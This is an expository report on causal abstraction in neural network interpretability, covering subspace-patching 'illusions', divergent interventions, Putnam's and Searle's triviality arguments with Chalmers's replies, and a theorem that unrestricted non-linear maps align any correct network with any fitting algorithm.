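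Satisfying a formal definition of abstraction doesn't settle what counts as an intervention either. In one of their examples, they recode a variable with four equally likely values as two binary digits. The digits are independent, so the high-level model has no connection between them. But any action that sets the original variable to 1 fixes both digits at 0. If this counts as setting the second digit, the model wrongly predicts that the first is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model still meets Beckers and Halpern's basic definition, in which τ determines ω. It fails their stronger definition because no low-level intervention sets one digit alone.

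For a neural network, then, all the uncertainty is in how to translate activations into high-level variables. The investigator has to find this translation, which together with the cells determines ω.

### A patch through a dormant pathway

When researchers used DAS to find coordinates to swap between runs, they disagreed about whether the swap counted as intervening on a high-level variable. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that such a swap, which they call a *subspace patch*, can change the answer as predicted even when the network does not normally use the swapped coordinate.

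A layer's activations can be treated as a point in space, and a coordinate as a direction in that space (a vector of length 1). A patch moves the base's point along the direction until its position in that direction matches the source's. This changes the output only if base and source differ along the direction and later layers respond to movement along it. Makelov and colleagues noticed that a direction halfway between two others can get one of these properties from each. Along one of the two, the *disconnected* direction, activations vary with the input, but this variation doesn't affect later layers. Along the other, the *dormant* direction, activations never vary, but later layers would respond if they did.

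Their example network copies its input x to its output through three hidden units. The units h1 and h3 both equal x, h2 is always 0, and the output is 2·h2 + h3. So h1 is disconnected from the output, h2 is dormant, and h3 carries the signal. The table shows patches from a source with x = 5 into a base with x = 1.

| Patch | h1, h2, h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h1 alone | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
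| h2 alone | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h3 alone | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| halfway between h1 and h2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the patch takes the difference between source and base in h1 and adds half of it to each of h1 and h2. Since h2 has a weight of 2, the output rises by the full 4. The edit that sets B1 in M* similarly reads a variable that the circuit ignores and writes to one that the circuit uses.

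Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model is given an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to someone. The correct next word is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Earlier research had found that parts of layers 7 and 8 send a signal about the position of the repeated name, and that parts of layers 9 to 11 use it. The signal travels through the *residual stream*, a running total to which each part of the network adds its output. The MLP in layer 8, a block of ordinary units, seemed to contribute almost nothing. The team used DAS to look for the position signal in both the residual stream and this MLP. They measured what percentage of the model's preference for the right name (in log-odds) each patch removed. If a patch removes 100 per cent, the model favours neither name on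 average.

| Patched part | Preference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

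By their standard, a genuine direction should keep its effect when researchers remove the part of it that has no effect on later layers, and should fit what other experiments show about the component. The direction in the residual stream meets this standard, while the one in the MLP loses most of its effect. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that such directions depend little on what the MLP has learned.

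Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They repeated the experiment and got nearly the same results, with an interchange intervention accuracy of 4 per cent in the MLP and 70 per cent in the residual stream. They judge a direction by this accuracy, so they take 4 per cent to mean that DAS found nothing in the MLP. So both sides accept the direction in the residual stream, and neither thinks that the MLP carries the position signal.

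Wu and colleagues do disagree with Makelov and colleagues about the 46.7 per cent, pointing out that a patch can remove half of a preference without changing the model's answer, for example by lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a network often spreads a signal over several components, so three patches of this size together would reliably change the answer.

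Wu and colleagues also applied the removal test to the copying network. The direction h3, which carries the signal, has a component that the output ignores. When they removed this component and patched along the rest of h3, the output reached only 1.8 instead of 5, so h3 lost 80 per cent of its effect and counted as an illusion. This result depends on the length of the remaining arrow. Wu and colleagues left it shorter than 1, whereas Makelov and colleagues define a patch by an arrow of length 1. Neither version of the test favours h3 in this network. When the arrow is stretched to length 1, the output is exactly 5 and h3 passes, but so does the halfway direction. With the shorter arrow, the halfway direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, twice as much as h3.

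Makelov and colleagues concede a more basic point about the example, which is that h3 and the halfway direction can swap roles when we change coordinates. Suppose we describe the hidden layer by three other perpendicular directions: (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 2) and (−1, 1, 1). The first is the halfway direction, which now carries the signal. The second is disconnected and the third is dormant. Adding the second and third and dividing by three gives (0, 0, 1), which is h3, so h3 is now the mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction.

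They reply that a similar change of coordinates in GPT-2 would have to mix activations from different components, such as MLPs and attention heads, and that these seem to do different kinds of work. They also admit that it is hard to define the "ground truth" against which an explanation would be illusory. Perhaps the MLP really contains two signals about the names that normally cancel out, and the patch separates them. They think this unlikely, because the same reasoning would find such a pair in almost every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The dispute was a friendly one: Atticus Geiger, who signed the reply, is also an author of the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

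### States that no input produces

The halfway patch puts the copying network into the state 3, 2, 1, which no input can produce. Rejecting the patch for that reason would also rule out patching h3 alone, which gives 1, 0, 5. No input produces that state because h1 and h3 are equal on every input. Wu and colleagues write that interchange interventions stay within the states that inputs produce. Each copied value does come from a real run, but the combination may be one that no input produces.

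Some interventions leave a network in a state that an ordinary input also produces. In the small equality network, the interchange intervention on B1 left the first layer in the state 1, 0, 0, 1, which is also its state on the input 1, 0, 0, 1. This works because the two pairs vary independently and no other unit in the layer responds to the first pair. If a layer holds two copies of the same information, or if two high-level variables always go together in the data, changing one without the other creates a new combination.

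*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls an altered state *divergent* if it lies outside the range that inputs of the intended kind produce. Divergence can be harmless, but it is a problem when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on ordinary inputs of that kind but affects behaviour under the intervention. The experiment may then reveal little about how the network normally gets its answers. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), divergence is common with several methods, including DAS, and a training penalty that reduces it overall does not target the harmful part. The paper provides a ground truth for which interventions are harmful and scores detectors against it.

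How much a dormant pathway matters depends on the claim being made. Makelov and colleagues discuss a fact-editing method that can make a model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome by changing the weights of one MLP. They show that such an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway. The edit still serves its purpose, which is to change the model, but its success doesn't show that the model stored the fact in that MLP.

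### Fixing the operations in advance

Interventions can refute a mapping if the investigator first specifies which operation sets which variable, which inputs and states are allowed, and what counts as success. For example, the unit g3 in the small equality network predicted B1 perfectly, but the mapping between them failed when someone copied g3's value from one run to another.

With DAS, the researchers don't know the operation in advance. The search adjusts a rotation until the swaps have the effects that the high-level model predicts, and the researchers then treat those swaps as interventions on its variables. This is uncomfortably close to what Sofia does, but DAS can fail, because the researchers choose the layer, the number of coordinates and the restriction to rotations before the search begins, and they can test the learned rotation on inputs that the search didn't use.

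Makelov and colleagues did this with GPT-2, using test sentences with new names, objects, places and wording. In another experiment, they learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. Wu and colleagues object that this second experiment supports only a trivial high-level model, which returns whatever answer belongs to the source.

The restriction to rotations matters just as much as the new inputs. Each kind of recoding the investigator allows gives the search another way to make the predictions come true. If some allowed recoding will always make them come true, we learn no more about the network by finding one than Omar learned about A and B from his third attempt.

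## The argument that every object implements every computation

Philosophers were discussing the problem of overly permissive mappings decades before anyone searched a neural network for a mapping, using buckets, rocks and walls as examples. In the 1970s Ian Hinckfuss asked his colleagues to consider a pail of water standing in the sun, where a great deal happens at the molecular scale. In *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), Shagrir reports the point of the example, which is that the pail implements the functional organisation of a human being under a suitable grouping of the water's states.

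This was awkward for *functionalism*, the view that having a mind depends on how a system's internal states interact with one another and with inputs and outputs, whatever the system is made of. The computational version holds that anything that runs the right program has a mind. If a pail of water also runs that program, either the pail has a mind or that version is wrong.

### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam gave functionalism its name and later turned against it. In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988), he set out to prove that every ordinary object exposed to its surroundings implements every finite automaton. A *finite automaton* is an abstract machine with a finite number of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam began with *inputless* automata, whose next state depends only on the present one. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State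 Automaton?*, quotes the central steps, which go roughly as follows:

1. An ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Putnam's reason is that light and gravity from some natural clock always reach it and leave it slightly different.
2. Divide a stretch of time into intervals, one for each stage of the automaton's run. For each interval, collect all the total states that the object passes through. By step 1, no state belongs to two collections.
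3. Write the automaton's run next to the intervals. If an automaton state occurs in several intervals, lump their collections together, and count the object as being in that automaton state whenever it is in any of them.
4. Given the laws of nature and the influences that reach the object from outside, its state in one interval determines its state in the next. The transitions are therefore causal.

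One example involves a rock between 12:00 and 12:04 and two automata. The first automaton is a traffic light that cycles through green, amber and red. The second is a blinker that alternates between on and off.

| Interval | State of the rock | Traffic light | Blinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 to 12:01 | r1 | green | on |
| 12:01 to 12:02 | r2 | amber | off |
| 12:02 to 12:03 | r3 | red | on |
| 12:03 to 12:04 | r4 | green | off |

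"Green" means "r1 or r4" for the traffic light, and "on" means "r1 or r3" for the blinker. All three of the rock's transitions obey both rules. The first step of the proof is essential because if r1 and r2 were the same state, that state would have to count as both green and amber.

A rock has no buttons or display, so Putnam made a weaker claim about automata with inputs and outputs. He argued that any object with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton that shares them. He thought even this weaker claim undermined functionalism. Behaviourists had held that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways, and functionalists tried to improve on this by also requiring the right inner states. If every object that behaves correctly also has those states, the requirement adds nothing, so Putnam concluded that "'functionalism', if it were correct, would imply behaviorism!"

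### Searle's wall

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, reached a similar conclusion with a much simpler argument. He said that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would run any program, including any that the brain runs.

He didn't prove this, but Shagrir credits Jack Copeland with proving in 1996 that, for any algorithm and any object with enough distinguishable parts, some labelling of the parts makes the object fit the algorithm. Copeland disliked the result and blamed the definition of implementation. He proposed excluding labels that someone assigns only after seeing what the object did.

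Searle agreed that a tighter definition of computation could probably block the conclusion that a wall implements a program, but he thought it wouldn't solve the real problem. We define a carburettor by its physical effects, so nobody says you can make one out of pigeons. People do say that about computers, because a computer is anything whose states someone can treat as 0s and 1s. Being a 0 or a 1 isn't a physical property, so an observer has to assign them. Similarly, he argued, we might find an object in nature shaped like a chair, but it functions as a chair only for people who use it as one. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he concluded that the claim that the brain is a computer isn't even false, because it has no clear meaning.

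Searle concedes that we could discover a pattern of events in his brain with the same structure as the text editor running on his computer. He denies only that such a pattern amounts to computing when nobody interprets it that way. Anyone who uses "implements" to mean just having the pattern can accept all of this and still say that implementation is a fact about the brain. But that fact is worth knowing only if most other objects lack the pattern, and Putnam claimed to have proved that every object has it.

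### What the rock would have done

Chalmers objects that Putnam's proof covers only what the rock happened to do. He argues that a rule such as "if the system is in state a, it moves to state b" must hold however the system got into state a.

Under this demand, the proof fails in two places. The fourth step fails because it relies on the influences that reach the rock during the next interval. Suppose a cloud had covered the sun at 12:01. The rock would have cooled a little and might have entered a state outside all four collections. In that case it would not have gone from "green" to "amber", so the transition depended on the weather.

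The other failure is that Putnam's mapping covers only the states that occur in a single run, while an automaton specifies what happens in all its runs. Suppose the traffic light also has a fault mode, in which it alternates between flashing and dark. The mapping assigns none of the rock's states to "flashing", so nothing about the rock makes it true that flashing would lead to dark.

Chalmers then repairs the proof himself. Suppose an object contains a *clock*, a part that goes through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a *dial*, a part that stays in whatever position it is put in. With the dial at 1, let the successive clock states count as green, amber, red, green and so on. With the dial at 2, let them count as flashing, dark, flashing and so on. Every conditional is then true. For example, if the object were in any state that counts as flashing, it would next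 be in one that counts as dark. So every object with a clock and a dial implements every inputless automaton, at least if the clock never runs out of new states. Most objects probably contain both, since even marks on a rock can serve as the dial.

He accepts this result and attributes it to the automata having no inputs. Like a wind-up toy, an automaton without inputs can only follow a fixed path that ends in a loop, or one of several such paths. He sees no reason to expect a theory of the mind to rest on such a structure.

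An automaton with inputs is harder to imitate, because its next state depends on the input as well as on the present state. A clock no longer helps, because it goes through the same sequence whatever the input is, but a memory that records every input does. Chalmers imagines one machine that outputs 0 whatever number it receives, and another that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 in either case. Suppose the first machine also has a dial and a complete record of its inputs. For each possible record, someone can calculate which state the prime-tester would be in after those inputs and map the record to that state. The dial takes care of any states that no record reaches. All the conditionals are again true, so the first machine implements the prime-tester, even though it never tests whether a number is prime. Chalmers writes of this result, "It seems that we are stuck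 with it." Putnam's charge of behaviourism would also be nearly right if minds depended on automata of this kind, because two people who behaved alike would have the same mental states, as long as each carried a video camera and a dial.

Some philosophers reject the demand for counterfactuals. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, on which every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton, meaning the states the automaton goes through on one run. Chalmers mentions a related puzzle from Tim Maudlin. Blocking a connection in a part of the brain that is idle at the moment makes some conditionals about the brain false, but it seems odd that this could change what the person is experiencing now. This is a difficulty for anyone who thinks that implementing a computation is enough for consciousness. It is less of a difficulty for a theory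 of computation alone, since a calculator with a disconnected 7 key computes less than it did before, even while someone is adding 2 and 3.

### States with parts

Chalmers's main answer is to use a different kind of automaton, the *combinatorial state automaton* (CSA). Each state of a CSA is a list of values, one for each component, and each component has its own rule for computing its next value from the current values and the inputs. To implement a CSA, an object must have a separate physical region for each component, and the rules must hold for every combination of values, including those that never occur.

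This blocks the third step of Putnam's proof, in which he attached labels to total states of the rock. Take a CSA with two components, X and Y, that swap their values at every step. Let the left half of a rock be X and the right half Y. Suppose that the left half, when in state l1, always moves to l2 whatever the right half is doing. The swap rule requires l2 to count as 0 if the right half was in a state that counts as 0, and as 1 if it was in a state that counts as 1. But l2 can have only one label. To implement even this small automaton, the left half's next state would have to depend on the right half's current state. Adding a separate memory to each half doesn't help, because each memory would still change independently of the other.

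Chalmers found one trick that works, which is to have every part record the complete previous state of all the parts. That again lets someone assign the labels by calculation. With three parts, the records triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start. No real object could keep such records for long. Chalmers thinks that such a system would not truly implement the CSA, but he admits that his definition wrongly counts it as an implementation.

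Without the requirement of separate regions, an object could implement the CSA even if it had no parts that interact. Suppose the object implements an ordinary automaton with four states called 00, 01, 10 and 11. We could define "X is 1" as "the object is in a state that counts as 10 or 11", and "Y is 1" as "the object is in a state that counts as 01 or 11". The object would then implement the CSA automatically.

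But the requirement is also too strict, as Chalmers acknowledges. It rules out a computer with virtual memory, which stores the same value in different places at different times, depending on where there is room. It would also rule out the small "p and q" network described earlier, since each of its inputs is spread over both hidden units. Chalmers suggests that some looser kind of independence might be enough, but he doesn't say what it is.

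Chalmers also thinks his account answers Searle, because the wall almost certainly lacks the causal organisation of WordStar, whatever anyone calls its states. Many objects implement several automata at once, and an observer may pick whichever description is useful, but whether each description is correct is still a matter of fact. In the terms of the first section, Chalmers defends determinacy but accepts that uniqueness fails.

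### Which states may go together

In 2009 Peter Godfrey-Smith suggested a further restriction, that the physical states grouped under one label should be physically similar as well as belonging to independent parts. This would exclude the sorted records in the prime-tester case. It would also exclude "r1 or r4", since those states have nothing in common except that the rock was in them when the traffic light was due to be green. But states can be similar in many respects and to different degrees, and Chalmers doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support this restriction. The restriction is also a problem for functionalists, who wanted to describe a system's organisation without regard to what it was made of.

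Even perfectly natural groupings of physical states leave some choice about which computation an object implements. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir describes an electrical gate with two inputs and one output. A voltage is low if it is under 2.5 volts, middling from 2.5 to 5, and high above 5. The gate's output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middling otherwise.

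| Inputs | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If middling and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| low, middling | middling | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | middling | 0, 1 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| middling, middling | middling | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| middling, high | middling | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

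The first grouping makes this an AND gate, which returns 1 only if both inputs are 1. The second makes it an OR gate, which returns 1 if at least one input is 1. Each grouping covers an unbroken range of voltages and supports all the counterfactuals. One could combine such gates into a large machine that implements two different automata with the same number of gates. Chalmers can accept this, since he never claimed that a system implements only one computation. But it means that causal structure and natural states together don't always determine a single computation.

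Matthias Scheutz proposed taking the groupings of physical states from an established physical theory. Circuit theory, for example, sorts voltages into types. A rock described by some large-scale theory probably implements only very simple automata. Shagrir calls this proposal an improvement on Chalmers and useful for computer science, but he sees a difficulty for functionalists who want to explain minds by computation. While an engineer can choose a theory to suit a machine's purpose, these functionalists can't choose one theory for brains and another for rocks just because brains have minds.

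On the semantic view, a physical state implements a computational state only if it also represents something. Shagrir counts Mark Sprevak among its supporters. The view rules out the rock, whose states don't represent traffic lights or anything else. It could also settle whether a gate computes AND or OR. If a high voltage stands for "this key has been turned" and anything lower stands for "it hasn't", the gate computes AND. However, functionalists hoped to explain how states come to represent things by the computations they take part in. If a state has to represent something before it can take part in a computation, that explanation is circular. Shagrir himself thinks that implementation in Chalmers's sense is necessary for computing but not sufficient, since stomachs and hurricanes also implement automata and nobody thinks they compute.

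Michael Rescorla avoids the circle in *Computational Implementation* (2016) by treating physical realisation as a primitive concept and leaving it undefined. He points out that philosophers haven't managed to define "cause", "person" or "knowledge" in simpler terms either. That is a fair point about definitions, but if someone sincerely thinks that the rock realises the traffic light, a primitive concept gives them no independent way to test that belief.

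Piccinini appeals instead to mechanisms and their functions. In his 2008 proposal, the computation a system performs depends on the task in which it is embedded, and therefore on how it interacts with its surroundings. For a computer, the relevant surroundings might be the keyboard and display, and for a brain, the sense organs and muscles. If the gate's output moves an arm whenever it exceeds 2.5 volts, the gate computes OR. Shagrir replies that the same ambiguity can arise outside the gate. Suppose a middling voltage moves the arm slightly and a high one moves it a lot. Which computation the gate performs then depends on whether a slight movement counts as moving. We could settle this by stipulating the exact physical movements that matter, but then a robot with metal arms could never perform the same computation as a person.

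Others are willing to accept Putnam's conclusion. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, argues that even if every object implements every computation, it doesn't follow that implementation is trivial, because we ascribe computations relative to a context. Scientists can then still use the notion, but which computation they ascribe to an object depends partly on the context, where Chalmers wanted it to depend on causal structure.

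Chalmers's reply also depends on more than the causal facts. The sentence "if the object were in state a, it would move to state b" is true or false only once someone has decided which physical states count as a and which as b. Putnam's original grouping fails Chalmers's test, but the groupings for the clock and dial pass it, and so do those for the machine with a record of its inputs. In both cases, someone chose the groupings to fit the desired automaton. The test therefore excludes false implementations only if something else limits the groupings. A later theorem about neural networks relies on the same freedom to choose groupings.

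Requiring separate regions is one such limit. Chalmers mentions two others, that each group should be a natural one and that a uniform causal mechanism should underlie each transition, but he doesn't claim to know how to make either precise. Shagrir thinks limits of this kind defeat the existing proofs about rocks and walls, and he knows of no new proof that overcomes them. But the limits still need a justification. A list of past inputs is a legitimate physical state, and the machine that always outputs 0 would respond to any new input as the labels predict. To deny that it tests for primes, we have to explain what is wrong with sorting its lists by the states of a prime-tester, and we can't do that by appealing to the machine's counterfactual behaviour.

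## The theorem that any network can be mapped to any algorithm

Chalmers's machine, which keeps a complete record of its inputs, counts as a prime-tester only because someone may sort its records in any way. In 2025 Sutter and colleagues proved a similar result for neural networks. If an investigator may recode each layer with any invertible function, then under five assumptions every algorithm that gives the same answers as the network is an abstraction of it.

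For this theorem, an algorithm is a causal model without loops or randomness that gives the right answer on every input. The theorem therefore applies only when the network and the algorithm solve the same task. For example, it implies that a network that plays chess perfectly implements every algorithm that chooses the same moves, as long as the algorithm is small enough to fit inside the network.

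"Abstraction" here means abstraction-under-translation with no limit on which translations are allowed. The input and output keep their ordinary meanings, and the swaps may use only values the network produces on some input or after earlier swaps. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's because it meets causal requirements that theirs did not.

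### What a transformer has to satisfy

The first assumption is that the possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. This holds for a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, because its inputs are finite strings of tokens (words or parts of words) from a finite vocabulary.

The theorem also requires that two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer. An ordinary ReLU layer can break this rule because it turns every negative number into zero. Sutter and colleagues prove that the rule holds with probability 1 for a transformer with random starting weights. Two inputs could produce the same activations only if some weight had one exact value determined by the other weights, and a weight drawn from a continuous range has zero probability of taking that value. The number of pairs of inputs is countable, so the probability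 that this happens for any pair is still zero. The proof doesn't extend to trained transformers, though earlier work on recovering text from its numerical encoding suggests that little information is lost.

The theorem also requires that, for each answer, every layer has some setting of its activations that makes the network score that answer above all others. Language models can fail to meet this condition because they compute scores for tens of thousands of tokens from a much shorter list of numbers, so some tokens may never get the highest score. Research that Sutter and colleagues cite found that this is possible in theory but rare in practice.

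The algorithm has to fit the order of the network's layers, so a variable that depends on another must go in a later layer. Each variable also needs its own unit, and each layer needs a spare one. Large models have plenty of units, so depth is the tighter limit. For example, an algorithm with a hundred successive steps won't fit into a network with fifty layers.

Finally, the network must solve the task correctly on every input. No language model does this on an open-ended task. But an investigator can meet the condition by leaving out the inputs that the network gets wrong, or by changing the algorithm to reproduce those mistakes.

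### A layer with four states

A very small network shows how the proof works. It has two binary inputs, p and q, and its task is to output p. Its one hidden layer has two units, u and v, which copy p and q respectively. The network outputs 1 if u is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so v has no effect on the output.

A roundabout algorithm for the same task first computes Z = XOR(p, q), which is 1 when p and q differ. It then outputs XOR(Z, q), which always equals p. To map the network to this algorithm, we recode the layer's four states with two new coordinates, c and r, where c stands for Z and r is spare.

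| Input p, q | u, v | c | r | Z | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Either coordinate alone identifies the input, so the cell map for Z is just a lookup table that sends codes 2 and 3 to 1, and codes 1 and 4 to 0.

Let the base input be 0, 0 and the source input 0, 1. The algorithm takes Z = 1 from the source and q = 0 from the base, so it outputs 1. Without the swap, it outputs 0 on both inputs. In the network, copying c from the source gives c = 2 and r = 1. No input produces this pair of codes, so we haven't yet decided which state of u and v it stands for. If we choose u = 5 and v = 21, the network outputs 1, as the algorithm requires.

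The next table gives the output that the algorithm requires for every swap.

| | Base 0, 0 | Base 0, 1 | Base 1, 0 | Base 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Source 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Source 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Source 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On the diagonal from top left to bottom right, source and base are the same input, so the swap changes nothing and the entries are the network's ordinary outputs. The other twelve entries correspond to pairs of codes that no input produces. For each of these pairs, we pick an unused state with u = 5 where the algorithm requires 1 and u = −5 where it requires 0. We use a different v each time to keep the recoding invertible.

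Another algorithm for the same task might need different outputs in those twelve places, in which case we would pick different states. The diagonal is the only part we cannot choose, which is why the network has to solve the task. In this small case, a simpler recoding, c = XOR(u, v) and r = v, would also have worked for Z, but the lookup table works for every algorithm.

### From one layer to a whole network

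The general proof goes through the layers in order, starting from the input. Every state that can arise in a layer gets a list of codes, each of which is enough to identify the whole state. There are enough codes because the layer has only countably many states, including those produced by earlier swaps, while a real-valued coordinate has uncountably many values. The cell map for a variable then looks up the value that the algorithm gives that variable.

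Swaps within the layer create new combinations of codes, and these are countable too. Each combination needs an unused state that leads to the required answer. By assumption, at least one state of the layer leads to that answer. Because the network's output changes continuously, all states close enough to that one lead to it as well. This gives uncountably many candidates, so an unused one is always available. The spare coordinate keeps its code during a swap, so the next lookup table can still use its record of what happened in earlier layers.

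This is much like the machine that records its inputs. Chalmers's requirement of separate regions doesn't rule out the construction, because different variables have separate coordinates once the investigator has recoded the layer.

The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision. A 32-bit number has about four billion possible values, far fewer than the number of possible prompts, so a single coordinate couldn't hold a separate code for each prompt. Four billion codes are still enough for the limited set of sentences in an experiment.

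### Searching for the maps

Sutter and colleagues then looked for such mappings with the alignment search described earlier. They compared three versions of the search. The first used no recoding, so it could select only whole units. The second used linear recoding, as in the 2023 experiments. The third used a RevNet, an invertible neural network whose size they could vary.

On hierarchical equality, they trained a network with three layers of 16 units, which answered more than 99 per cent of cases correctly. With linear maps, the IIA of the pair-by-pair algorithm M fell sharply in the third layer, much as in 2023, but with non-linear maps it was nearly perfect in all three layers. So the finding that the comparisons are available early in the network and not later depends on using linear maps. With the largest non-linear maps, IIA also exceeded 80 per cent in the first layer of an untrained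 network with random weights.

In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues used the six-object task from the start of this report, but this time they trained networks to follow a particular procedure. They rewarded the networks when swaps between chosen units in the second layer had the effects that the procedure predicts, which makes these networks the strongest candidates for having a procedure of their own. A network trained on the first researcher's procedure, which joins two "and" results with "or", matched it perfectly under linear maps and matched her colleague's at about 75 per cent. A network trained on his procedure matched his perfectly and hers at about 65 per cent. Under non-linear maps the gap almost disappeared in both cases, so those maps could not be used to tell which procedure a network had been trained to follow.

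The team also studied Pythia, a family of language models with published versions from many stages of training. They used the task with two names, in which the model has to continue "Kristi gave it to" with the other friend's name. The algorithm's one intermediate variable records whether the first or the second friend is giving. Of the four models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, only the larger two learned the task. Yet non-linear maps in the middle layer reached a perfect IIA on randomly initialised models of all four sizes. The maps also aligned the algorithm with the two trained models that can't do the task, though less accurately. Sutter and colleagues suspect that late in training the small models' activations concentrate in a few directions, which makes the information harder to extract.

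The largest of the four models began to succeed at the task around training step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before training, so its score didn't show when the model learned the task. The linear maps' score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, which makes linear maps look more informative about the network. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

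### Why a network that fails the task can pass

A random network doesn't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but the table of swaps shows how it can still get a perfect IIA score. IIA counts only runs with a swap, which are nearly always off the diagonal because the source and base are different inputs. In those runs, the recoding determines which state the network ends up in, and therefore its answer. The network's own mistakes are on the diagonal, where IIA rarely counts them.

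Suppose the connections into the small network's hidden layer were scrambled, so that its ordinary answers were wrong but the four inputs still led to four different states. We could reuse the same codes for those states and the same twelve choices for the swaps. Every swap between different inputs would still match the algorithm, but a single run without a swap would show that the network gives wrong answers.

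The method therefore requires little of a network. The layer must map different inputs to different states, some state must produce each answer, and the search must find a suitable map. Random transformers meet the first requirement with probability 1.

### How far overfitting explains the result

Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their proof is "a form of extreme overfitting". It shows that a perfect map exists, but it constructs the map using complete knowledge of the network's states and of how later layers respond to them. The proof does not guarantee that a search will find such a map from limited data, or that the map will work on new inputs.

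One algorithm for hierarchical equality shows that training can fail to find a map even when one exists. The algorithm copies the first object into a variable and does all the comparing in a single later step. This solves the task, but no kind of map raised the algorithm's IIA much above 50 per cent on the trained network. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on 1.28 million examples, it stayed below 55 per cent even on those examples. When they trained it on 1,000 examples, it got more than 99 per cent of them right, presumably by memorising them.

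They checked whether the network had lost the identity of the first object. Among 1.28 million inputs they found no two with the same activations, so the information was probably still there, but it was hard to extract. In the third layer, the closest states with the same results for both comparisons were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest with different results were about 0.015 apart, some 45 times as far. In the inputs, the second distance was less than twice the first. The network had made the differences between objects very small, and the RevNet probably wasn't large enough to separate the objects again.

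Testing on new inputs can expose memorisation. In the main Pythia experiments, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for the test, they could no longer find a working map for the random model with 410 million weights. For the trained model of the same size, which had learned the task, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map fairly well.

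However, testing on new inputs may not catch a map that has learned to work out the answers instead of memorising them. In the equality experiments, the test objects were freshly drawn lists of numbers, and the non-linear maps still scored above 80 per cent on a random network. They also matched both procedures on the six-object networks. A lookup table couldn't do that. More likely, the map does some of the computing itself. The activations of a random layer still contain the objects, and a RevNet can learn to compare them before the swap takes place. Sutter and colleagues point to an earlier dispute about probes, where a powerful enough probe could learn a property instead of finding it in the network.

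Geiger and colleagues put more emphasis on how hard these maps are to find, describing the interventions as so complex that multi-layer reversible networks failed to learn them. That description fits the results for the algorithm that copies the first object, but not those for the other algorithms, where the same kind of map was nearly perfect.

### Accepting the conclusion

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's implication that, if every recoding is admissible, such a network really does implement every algorithm for its task that fits inside it. They keep this minimal definition of implementation because it still provides the control that the interventionist account requires.

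In the small network, this control is real but not very impressive. The investigator makes the output 1 by raising u to 5, and anyone who knows that the output depends on u could do the same without knowing about Z. Everything specific to Z comes from the lookup table, and whoever wrote the table had to work out the algorithm's answers beforehand.

Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem with *internal model principles*, which let us infer something about an agent's internal structure from its success at a task. One, published by Conant and Ashby in 1970, is that any good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Researchers often welcome such principles because they narrow down what a successful agent can be like. But the principles don't restrict the mapping between the agent and the model, or specify how the agent represents anything. Geiger and colleagues suggest viewing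 the new theorem just as positively. Its proof provides, in principle, a method for controlling a network through any algorithm that suits it.

The comparison also raises Putnam's worry about behaviourism again, since any network with correct answers and enough capacity is now guaranteed to have the algorithm's inner structure. If two networks gave the same answers on familiar inputs but only one failed on unfamiliar ones, attributing an algorithm to them couldn't explain the difference, because both would implement the same algorithms.

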